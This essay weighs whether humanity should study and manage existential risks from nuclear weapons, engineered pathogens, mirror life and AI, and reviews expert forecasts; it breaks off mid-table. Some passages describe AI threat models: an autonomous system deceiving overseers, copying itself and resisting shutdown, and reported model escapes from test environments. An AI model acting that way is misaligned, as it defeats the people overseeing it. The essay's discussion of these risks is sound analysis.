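# Should humanity study and manage existential risks from technology, or accept them?

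## What existential risk is, and what accepting it could mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The most discussed examples are nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI). One view, which can be called "active management", holds that humanity should study such risks and work to lower them by adding safeguards, by slowing or redirecting research, or by forbidding some of it. Others would accept the risks. Some think the benefits justify them, some think nobody can stop the technology, and some think the danger is too speculative to act on.

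### What counts as existential

The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. Some harms are endurable, such as a stolen car for one person or a recession for a whole country. Others are terminal, such as a fatal crash for one person or a genocide that ends a people. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom counts a harm as terminal if it causes death or irreversible crippling, which for a single person might be severe brain damage or a lifetime in prison.

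Bostrom's 2002 definition covers any outcome that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, added two qualifications. The first is that the extinction must be premature, so a civilisation that flourishes for billions of years and then dies with the last stars has not suffered an existential catastrophe. The second is that the lost potential must be for *desirable* development, which makes the concept partly a value judgement. Bostrom would count a future of immensely capable machines with no conscious experience as a catastrophe, however rich it was, but someone with other ideals might count different outcomes as catastrophes.

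Bostrom's definition also counts a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential catastrophe, because humanity cannot realise most of its potential without such technology. Critics of the field sometimes miss this. In *Existential Risks FAQ*, Bostrom (2013) says humanity should not stop technological progress, although he thinks it sensible to stop or delay particular technologies such as biological weapons.

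A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover. Examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and, according to Bostrom, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. He calls such risks "endurable", but adds that this does not mean acceptable. Permanent collapse falls between recoverable disaster and extinction, because people survive but never rebuild civilisation. One suggested reason they might not rebuild is that earlier generations have already used the coal, oil and ores that were easiest to reach. Bostrom thinks a collapsed civilisation might well rebuild eventually, and that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must therefore explain what would prevent recovery. It is hard to tell beforehand whether a disaster would be recoverable, since the same war could lead to either recovery or permanent collapse.

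### Natural and technological dangers

Asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural plagues could end humanity, but the species has lived with them for hundreds of thousands of years. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years, and extinction would probably take a larger one. Humanity's long survival is good but imperfect evidence that the natural risk per century is small, because any species able to examine its own record must have survived. New technologies have no such record, which is the main reason Bostrom attributes the great majority of existential risk in the coming centuries to human activity.

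In an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia, smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world (a "nuclear winter"), and the survivors might be too few or too poor to rebuild.

The fear about engineered pathogens is that a virus could kill most of the people it infects but take so long to cause symptoms that carriers spread it across the world before anyone notices. Such lethality has a precedent in animals. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

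For AI, Bostrom's example was a superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer to do so, killing the person who asked. It does this because its goal was badly specified and it has enough power to pursue it, not out of malice. More recent accounts, such as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), describe a less exotic route in which an autonomous system deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down.

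Nobody knows that any of these would kill everyone, but "risk" here depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still calls it the first man-made existential risk, because those who had to decide could not yet be sure. He compares this to standing outside a cave that may contain a hungry lion, which is unsafe for you until you find out whether it does.

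### How the worry spread

Scientists took up the subject of existential risk after Hiroshima. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces its history through the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which veterans of the bomb project founded in 1945, and the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

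Then in 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the future doesn't need us" in *Wired*. As The Register (2000) reported, Joy worried most that the products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves destructively. He thought these technologies more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction because they need no large facilities or rare raw materials, and he proposed giving up some of the research. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees published the book *Our Final Century?*, which put the odds that present civilisation would last the century at no better than even. Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, feared that ordinary people would come to hold destructive power once reserved for the leaders of nuclear states, so that a single embittered loner "could be one too many". Tickell, reviewing the book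 in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, expressed "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense". Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had worked on the subject since 2006, and by 2013 Bostrom could also point to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a Cambridge centre then being set up.

Most people, though, first encountered the question in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had also worked at its rival OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Both companies had already announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems, as Huamani recalled in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers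 of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance of extinction within a decade above one in ten, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making sure it acts as people intend.

The post drew over 110 million views, while Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference mostly to timing. By September a majority of Americans already opposed rapid data centre construction, and politicians of both parties responded to Coxon within about two days. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. True warnings can spread this way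 as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience isn't evidence either way.

The insiders' agreement is better evidence because they see models that the public does not, but it is still hard to weigh. Critics quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) say that the companies are talking up their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them. This suspicion applies less to a man who has just left a company, though he could be sincere and still be mistaken.

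### Three reasons to accept a risk

Someone may grant that AI could kill everyone and still want it for the cures and wealth it might bring, just as a patient may choose a dangerous operation because the disease is worse. Since this person already accepts that the danger exists, an answer has to address how large the benefits are, how likely the loss is, and whether a slower route would bring most of the benefits with less danger.

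Inevitabilism is the view that someone will build the technology whatever anyone else chooses, so attempts at prevention can only delay it. Arguing that extinction would be terrible does not answer this view. The relevant questions are whether societies have ever held back a tempting technology, and what they can still influence if they cannot. In 2002 Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but he did not conclude that nothing could be done. Governments and funders might still change the order in which technologies arrive, for instance by getting vaccines and sensors ready before biological weapons spread.

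Others think the risk is too small or too uncertain to act on. History partly supports them, since people have predicted the end of the world many times. Bostrom concedes that some of the failed predictions at least looked scientific, such as those of Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome in the early 1970s. Answering this group requires evidence and some account of how to decide when evidence is thin. Bostrom begins his answer by pointing out that reassuring calculations can be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and in those cases the real chance is one in a thousand. The possibility of error alone then contributes a risk of about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. This is a good reason to distrust tiny estimates, but it is less useful for choosing what to worry about,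 because one can make the same argument about almost any imaginable disaster.

A person can hold one of the three positions without holding the others. An engineer might think that AI will quite possibly kill everyone, hate the prospect, and keep building it because a competitor would build it otherwise. A man with a fatal illness might believe that governments could easily stop AI research and hope that they don't. An economist might find the current evidence for danger worthless but support a ban if better evidence came in.

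Bostrom's position in 2002 was more mixed. He wrote that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what", and he wanted superintelligence early because it could help against other threats. So he accepted its risk as unavoidable and, to some extent, worth taking, but he denied that it was small and argued throughout for actively managing it. Someone who says a risk is unavoidable, worth taking and small is usually retreating from one reason to the next, and it is fair to ask which one they rely on.

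### Whose losses count

Whether a gamble is worth taking depends partly on whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, the only effects that matter are those on people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. On an impersonal view, the welfare of people who might come to exist also matters.

Suppose 10 of the 100 people on an island will die of a disease unless everyone takes a drug. The drug cures the disease but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the islanders refuse it, 10 people die. If they take it, the expected number of deaths is 1 (1 per cent of 100), so taking the drug is better on a person-affecting view.

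Suppose also that the island, if it survives, will have 10,000 descendants with good lives, and that their number does not depend on whether the 10 patients recover. Taking the drug then carries an expected loss of 101 lives, 1 per cent of 10,100, compared with 10 for refusing it. On an impersonal view that gives each of those possible lives full weight, refusing is the right choice.

The person-affecting view still rules out reckless risks. If the drug had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected deaths among the living would be 20, and both views would reject it. But the two can disagree sharply about delay. Bostrom noted that if "desirable" means desirable for people now alive, even a smooth passage to a far better world eighty years from now would be a disaster, because nearly all of those people would die before it came. He left open whether to define it that way. On an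 impersonal view, waiting eighty years matters little if it makes the passage safer. Bostrom's larger argument, from the enormous number of lives the future could hold, depends on counting people who may never exist.

### What the case for management has to show

Someone who wants society to manage an existential risk is committed to five claims:

1. The risk is real.
2. People can learn something useful about it before it strikes.
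3. Reducing it is worth what that costs, including the benefits that come later or never.
4. There are steps that would in fact reduce it.
5. Those steps would not do more harm than the risk itself.

People who call the danger too small or too uncertain dispute the claims about reality and study. Those who would take the gamble dispute the claim about cost, and inevitabilists doubt that any step would work. Others dispute the claim about harm, including some who accept everything else on the list, and some of Bostrom's writing supports their case. He warns that speculative talk of doom could be used to excuse aggression, oppressive security agencies and limits on civil liberties, and that clumsy precautions might raise the total risk. He also argued in 2002 that, in an extreme case, a coalition might have to use force against a country that refused to regulate self-replicating machines.

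Someone who gives each of the five claims an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give only about a 33 per cent chance to all five being true. That can still be enough to justify a cheap precaution, since people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. An expensive or coercive precaution needs better support. Waiting for proof is not always possible, because societies usually learn to handle a danger by suffering it and correcting their mistakes, which they could not do after extinction.

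Studying a risk needs less justification than managing it. It makes sense to investigate a danger before knowing whether anyone can reduce it, because the investigation may be how we find out. In 2013, Bostrom thought research was a strong candidate for the most cost-effective way to address existential risk. But research can also be dangerous. The scientists who made the lethal mousepox strain soon published their work in the open literature, where anyone who wanted to try something similar with smallpox could read it.

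## What studying these risks has found and changed

Physicists studied whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it could not. Climate scientists have studied what the smoke from a nuclear war would do, but they still disagree about how much smoke there would be. Some biologists who had hoped to build a mirror-image bacterium worked out what it might do outside the laboratory, and now want nobody to build one.

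### Could a bomb ignite the air?

At very high temperatures, light atomic nuclei collide hard enough to fuse, which releases energy. During the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, scientists worried that the explosion would fuse nitrogen nuclei in the surrounding air, and that the heat would ignite the air next to it and spread the reaction around the planet. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

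Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the reasoning in August 1946, a year after the first bombs, in a report that Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. A fusion reaction spreads through air only if each newly heated patch produces more energy than it loses. Nitrogen would produce most of the energy, because the oxygen and argon in air are much more stable. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which pick up energy from the fast nuclei and radiate it. Air is so transparent that this radiation escapes without heating the next patch. The three physicists therefore looked for an ignition point, the temperature above which fusion would produce energy faster than radiation carried it away.

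Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that all the energy released would first heat other nuclei, where it could cause more fusion. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was thin at the highest temperatures, which bothered them. But a bomb would have to heat a large volume of air to those temperatures, and a large volume loses additional energy because escaping radiation collides with hot electrons and carries off more of their energy.

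The report ends less confidently than it begins. It does not rule out some more complicated kind of burning, and says that the lack of good experimental data "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, did some of that work in 1979 and found that neither the air nor the sea could sustain the reaction. The oceans could burn only if they held about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they do, and igniting them would then take a bomb of some 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest ever tested.

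Earlier calculations of this kind had reassured the project's physicists enough to go ahead with the first test in July 1945. James Conant, who watched it, was so stunned by the amount of light that he briefly thought the air had caught fire after all.

### The test that went wrong

On 1 March 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, its scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but it was 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty against testing in the atmosphere.

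The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which was far more powerful than predicted, is a well-known example of a mistaken model. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gave the usual explanation, which experts repeated for decades, that the designers had overlooked the reactions of lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the fuel. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reject this explanation. When they reran the problem with modern Los Alamos software, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and a colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's own programs. They suspect some other fault in the original calculations and think the real cause may never be fully understood.

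The 1946 calculation by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller is more reliable than the one for Castle Bravo, though both came from excellent physicists at the same laboratory. The designers of Castle Bravo needed a best estimate of what a new device would do, and such an estimate can be too high or too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that one quantity stayed below another, so they could choose every doubtful assumption to overstate the danger. Cautious assumptions do not, however, protect against a process that nobody has thought of.

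### When the argument is riskier than the risk

Bostrom's warning that reassuring calculations can be wrong has an exact form, which Ord and colleagues set out. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the chance of X given A. A safety report supplies P(X|A) and nothing else.

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in 100 million. Suppose also that one such report in 200 contains a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 when the report is flawed. Sound reports then contribute about one in 100 million to the total chance of disaster, while flawed ones contribute 0.005 × 0.001, or one in 200,000, which is five hundred times as much. Refining the original calculation would make almost no difference to the total. Adding a second, independent argument with a one in 100 chance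 of being flawed would reduce the total from about 500 in 100 million to about 6 in 100 million, because both arguments would fail together only once in 20,000 cases.

Even careful arguments are sometimes wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the same scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The error may be in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it to the case, or in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin thought the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

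Particle accelerators raised a question much like the one about the atmosphere. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter, and put the chance below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case, which relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. If the Earth had not survived, nobody would be alive to observe that. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year.

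So the argument was flawed, but the risk turned out to be lower than the argument had allowed. This matters for the weakest part of the formula, P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. For the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, Ord and colleagues reasoned that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be under 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. A physicist might reply that most mistakes in a safety argument leave the world as safe as it was, just as an arithmetic error in 1946 would not have made nitrogen burn. That seems right, so the formula can show that some reassurances are too strong, but not that an experiment is dangerous. *Judicial Review of Uncertain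 Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody should trust a figure that small, because the chance of an error in the physics is much larger.

One can raise the same doubt about dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a mechanism by which a pencil could destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel. The formula therefore helps decide what to do only when a risk has a plausible mechanism.

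### Nuclear winter

For nearly four decades after Hiroshima, the people planning for nuclear war gave little thought to smoke. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires from a nuclear war might produce enough smoke to darken the sky. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues estimated in *Science* how far temperatures would fall. In their model, smoke from a war of several thousand megatons encircled the northern hemisphere within two weeks and lowered land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons, exploded over large cities, could bring months of frost.

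The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the heat stored in the oceans. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which became known as "nuclear autumn". They wrote in 1986 that the global apocalypse predicted by the first studies was now vanishingly unlikely. But computers at the time could simulate the smoke for only a short period. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model in which sunlight heated the soot and lifted it above the rain, so that it stayed up for years. With 150 million tonnes of soot, the simulated world cooled by 7 or 8 °C on average and was still about 4 °C colder a decade later.

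Most of the dispute is now about that 150 million tonnes, which is an input to the climate model. That amount depends on how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. In 2018 a Los Alamos team simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that little soot rose high enough to have much effect on the climate. Robock's group objected that the simulated city contained too little flammable material. Experiments on large fires could settle some of this, but nobody can test the whole chain of events. Even the most alarming results do not amount to extinction. A 2022 study of harvests by Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people might starve after a war between the United States and Russia.

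The nuclear winter study gave leaders a new reason to fear a war, but the evidence that it affected their decisions is mostly Mikhail Gorbachev's recollection. He said in 2000 that the research by Russian and American scientists had been a great stimulus to act, and the world's stock of warheads did start to fall after 1986. But he was looking back about fifteen years, and he had other reasons to want arms control, including the cost of the arms race. The US Defense Department told Congress in 1985 that nuclear winter strengthened the case for what it was already doing, including its work on missile defence. Sagan had also described the findings in a Sunday magazine about two months before the *Science* paper came out, and critics kept accusing the group of campaigning.

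### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse them all. Evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse everything at once, but chemists can already make large mirror proteins and long strands of mirror DNA. Some researchers wanted to make whole mirror cells, partly to produce drugs that the body would break down slowly. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million towards designing and building them (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

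In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Some of them had long hoped to make such bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Experiments show that the body has trouble cutting up mirror proteins, which it must do to make many antibodies. The viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would not necessarily starve, since common bacteria can live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. The group therefore could not rule out lethal infections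 in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

The researchers considered making mirror bacteria dependent on a chemical found only in laboratories, but concluded that another laboratory could remove this safeguard fairly easily. They also thought mirror bacteria would bring little benefit, because chemists can make the useful mirror molecules in other ways. They therefore asked funders to refuse any project meant to create mirror bacteria, and asked governments to consider controls on the last few steps towards making them, without restricting work on individual mirror molecules.

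Official bodies responded quickly. Within weeks, Britain's Government Office for Science (2025) held a meeting that drew the same line between molecules and anything that can replicate itself. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a moratorium, as The Biologist reported in *Danger in the mirror*. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, asked for agreed red lines and a global forum. The most concrete step was the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued that July. It forbids federal funding for experiments that make biological agents dangerously more harmful, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms among them. The U.S. government had funded such work seven years earlier. Extending the ban to privately funded research would require new legislation.

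Not everyone accepts the danger of mirror life. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a recent symposium in Japan where one speaker still set out the advantages of making mirror life. Scientists also disagree about how early to stop the research. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would help make drugs but also bring a mirror cell much closer.

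Of these cases, mirror life is the best evidence that study can change what people do before anything goes wrong. But it was also an easy case. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) puts the technology 10 to 30 years away, so no company had a product to lose, and the useful research can be separated fairly cleanly from the dangerous research.

### When study adds danger

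Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The information may be a recipe, the news that something is possible, or a warning that draws attention to it. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that his organisation had noticed biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A published warning about an engineered disease could alert would-be attackers in the same way.

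The best-known dispute of this kind began in late 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States submitted papers on bird flu. The virus often kills the people it infects but rarely passes between them. Both teams had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Supporters said the results showed that a pandemic was possible and identified mutations for health officials to watch for. Opponents feared that someone would copy the work or that the virus would escape from a laboratory.

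That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked the journals to print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Flu researchers agreed to pause the work. The following March, after seeing revised papers and hearing more about the benefits, the board reversed its advice, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The journals published both papers in full. By the time anyone outside the laboratories had a say, the viruses existed and many people knew roughly how the teams had made them. Imperiale and Casadevall, who were founding members of the board, write in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026) that they find it reassuring that the debate over mirror life has come before the dangerous experiments.

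One reply to the objection is to release information in stages. People who find a flaw in software often tell its maker first and publish once it is fixed. The American policy of 2026 takes a small step in this direction by suggesting that journals review risky biology papers more strictly than usual. But nobody can fix the human body the way a company fixes a program, so delay helps only if people use the time to prepare vaccines or detectors.

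Secrecy has drawbacks too. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that secrecy would not work for mirror life, because the materials and skills exist around the world, and that it would make rival countries suspect each other of building it. Publishing why something is dangerous does less harm than publishing how to make it, although the two overlap. Any would-be attacker could learn from the 2024 warning that mirror bacteria might be a terrible weapon. But the warning also reached the scientists most likely to create them, by accident or out of ambition, at a time when nobody else could make them.

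Another reply is to study defences first, without making mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues recommend research on how immune systems react to individual mirror molecules and on ways to detect mirror bacteria, though they doubt that any defence could stop such bacteria once they had spread. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, now offers grants for experiments on the immune response and on which antibiotics would work. The results might show that Perrin is right and the danger is smaller than the warning suggested.

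## Estimating the probability of catastrophe

Knowing how a disaster could happen is not enough to estimate its probability. Insurers can estimate the risk of fire from records of past fires, but there are no past cases of technology causing human extinction. Most figures in public debate are therefore judgements by experts, experienced forecasters or people who work on AI. For AI, these estimates range from almost zero to about one in two.

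### The tournament of 2022

The largest early attempt to collect such judgements carefully was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. The other 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, biology and climate. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both in teams.

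An ordinary forecasting contest pays whoever turns out to be right, which doesn't work if the answer comes in 2100 or if nobody survives. For the long-run questions, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring". Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more the closer they came. The organisers hoped that the best way to predict what careful people would conclude was to think carefully about the question. They also awarded prizes for persuasive reasoning.

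The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median forecasts below are for 2100 and come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and Rose Hadshar's account of the AI questions.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
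| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the experts (only about 30 people) put the probability of extinction almost eight times higher than the superforecasters did. They disagreed least about nuclear war. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested this may be because a war would leave people alive on remote islands, whereas an AI could search for them. The superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction from engineered diseases was 0.01 per cent. The organisers asked about these diseases in a separate, later survey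 because their funders worried about information hazards.

### Why neither side moved

The organisers had hoped that experts and superforecasters would learn from each other, but after four months of discussion, with money on offer for good arguments, hardly anyone had changed their mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look harder for evidence that supports their own view when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. Its evidence is that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

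One participant's account suggests ordinary reasons for the failure. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Many of his fellow superforecasters saw the recent progress as another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

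Who took part also affected the numbers. About 42 per cent of the experts, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members prioritise existential risk. About half of the experts dropped out before the end. The experts' 3 per cent is therefore the view of a particular group of volunteers and does not show what AI researchers in general believe.

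The format of the question also affected the public's estimates. In a survey of the public, respondents who gave the chance of extinction as odds ("one in so many") put it about a million times lower than those who gave a percentage. An employee of the institute expected the format to affect experts and superforecasters less, which is plausible, but the tournament did not test this.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Much of the disagreement came from broad differences in worldview, which more facts about AI were unlikely to settle.

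### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent, to AI's actual results on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and to its gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The gold medal was the biggest surprise. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

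By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. They expected machines to be removing far more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than they were, and hydrogen to be cheaper. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual did worse than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

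The institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of the long-run risks. The most accurate forecasters did not agree about extinction, so they had no shared view that others could give more weight.

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since then. In 2025 the institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) lists 339 experts on the panel. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. A model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open, according to the Forecasting Research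 Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a year and a half of predictions about AI, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) recalls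 that leading forecasters had that summer put the chance of this happening in 2026 at 5 per cent. Specialised AI systems, which now match the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, have also underestimated AI progress.

### What those mistakes say about extinction

People who were wrong about AI's abilities are not necessarily wrong about its dangers. For AI to kill everyone, somebody must build a sufficiently capable system, the system must do things its makers don't want, and people must fail to stop it. A mistake about how soon the first will happen is not directly a mistake about the other two.

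The organisers of the 2022 tournament collected some evidence on how much the first step matters. They later asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent. Among the AI experts, it rose from 2 to 6 per cent. Assuming AGI therefore narrowed the gap between the groups from about ninefold to sixfold, so even a superforecaster who had foreseen all the recent progress might still have given a much lower estimate than the experts.

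The mistakes arguably deserve more weight than that. McCluskey's sceptical colleagues had a general rule that people who predict enormous effects from a new technology are usually wrong. Someone who used this rule to predict slow progress in AI, where it has just failed badly, may also have used it to dismiss extinction. But the rule works well elsewhere. Predicting no change was more accurate than most individuals on the 38 questions, and Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

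The forecasters' mistakes weaken low estimates for the near future most. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from AI by 2030, and only a 1 per cent chance of AGI by then. Anyone who now thinks AGI by 2030 is much likelier than that should no longer rely on the one-in-a-million estimate. But the forecasters' errors on AI benchmarks aren't enough to work out a new one.

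### The 2026 panel

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the panel answered questions about large disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used the same threshold as the tournament, the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, but asked for separate forecasts depending on how AI develops by 2030. In the slow version AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid version it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of a catastrophe related to AI:

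| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
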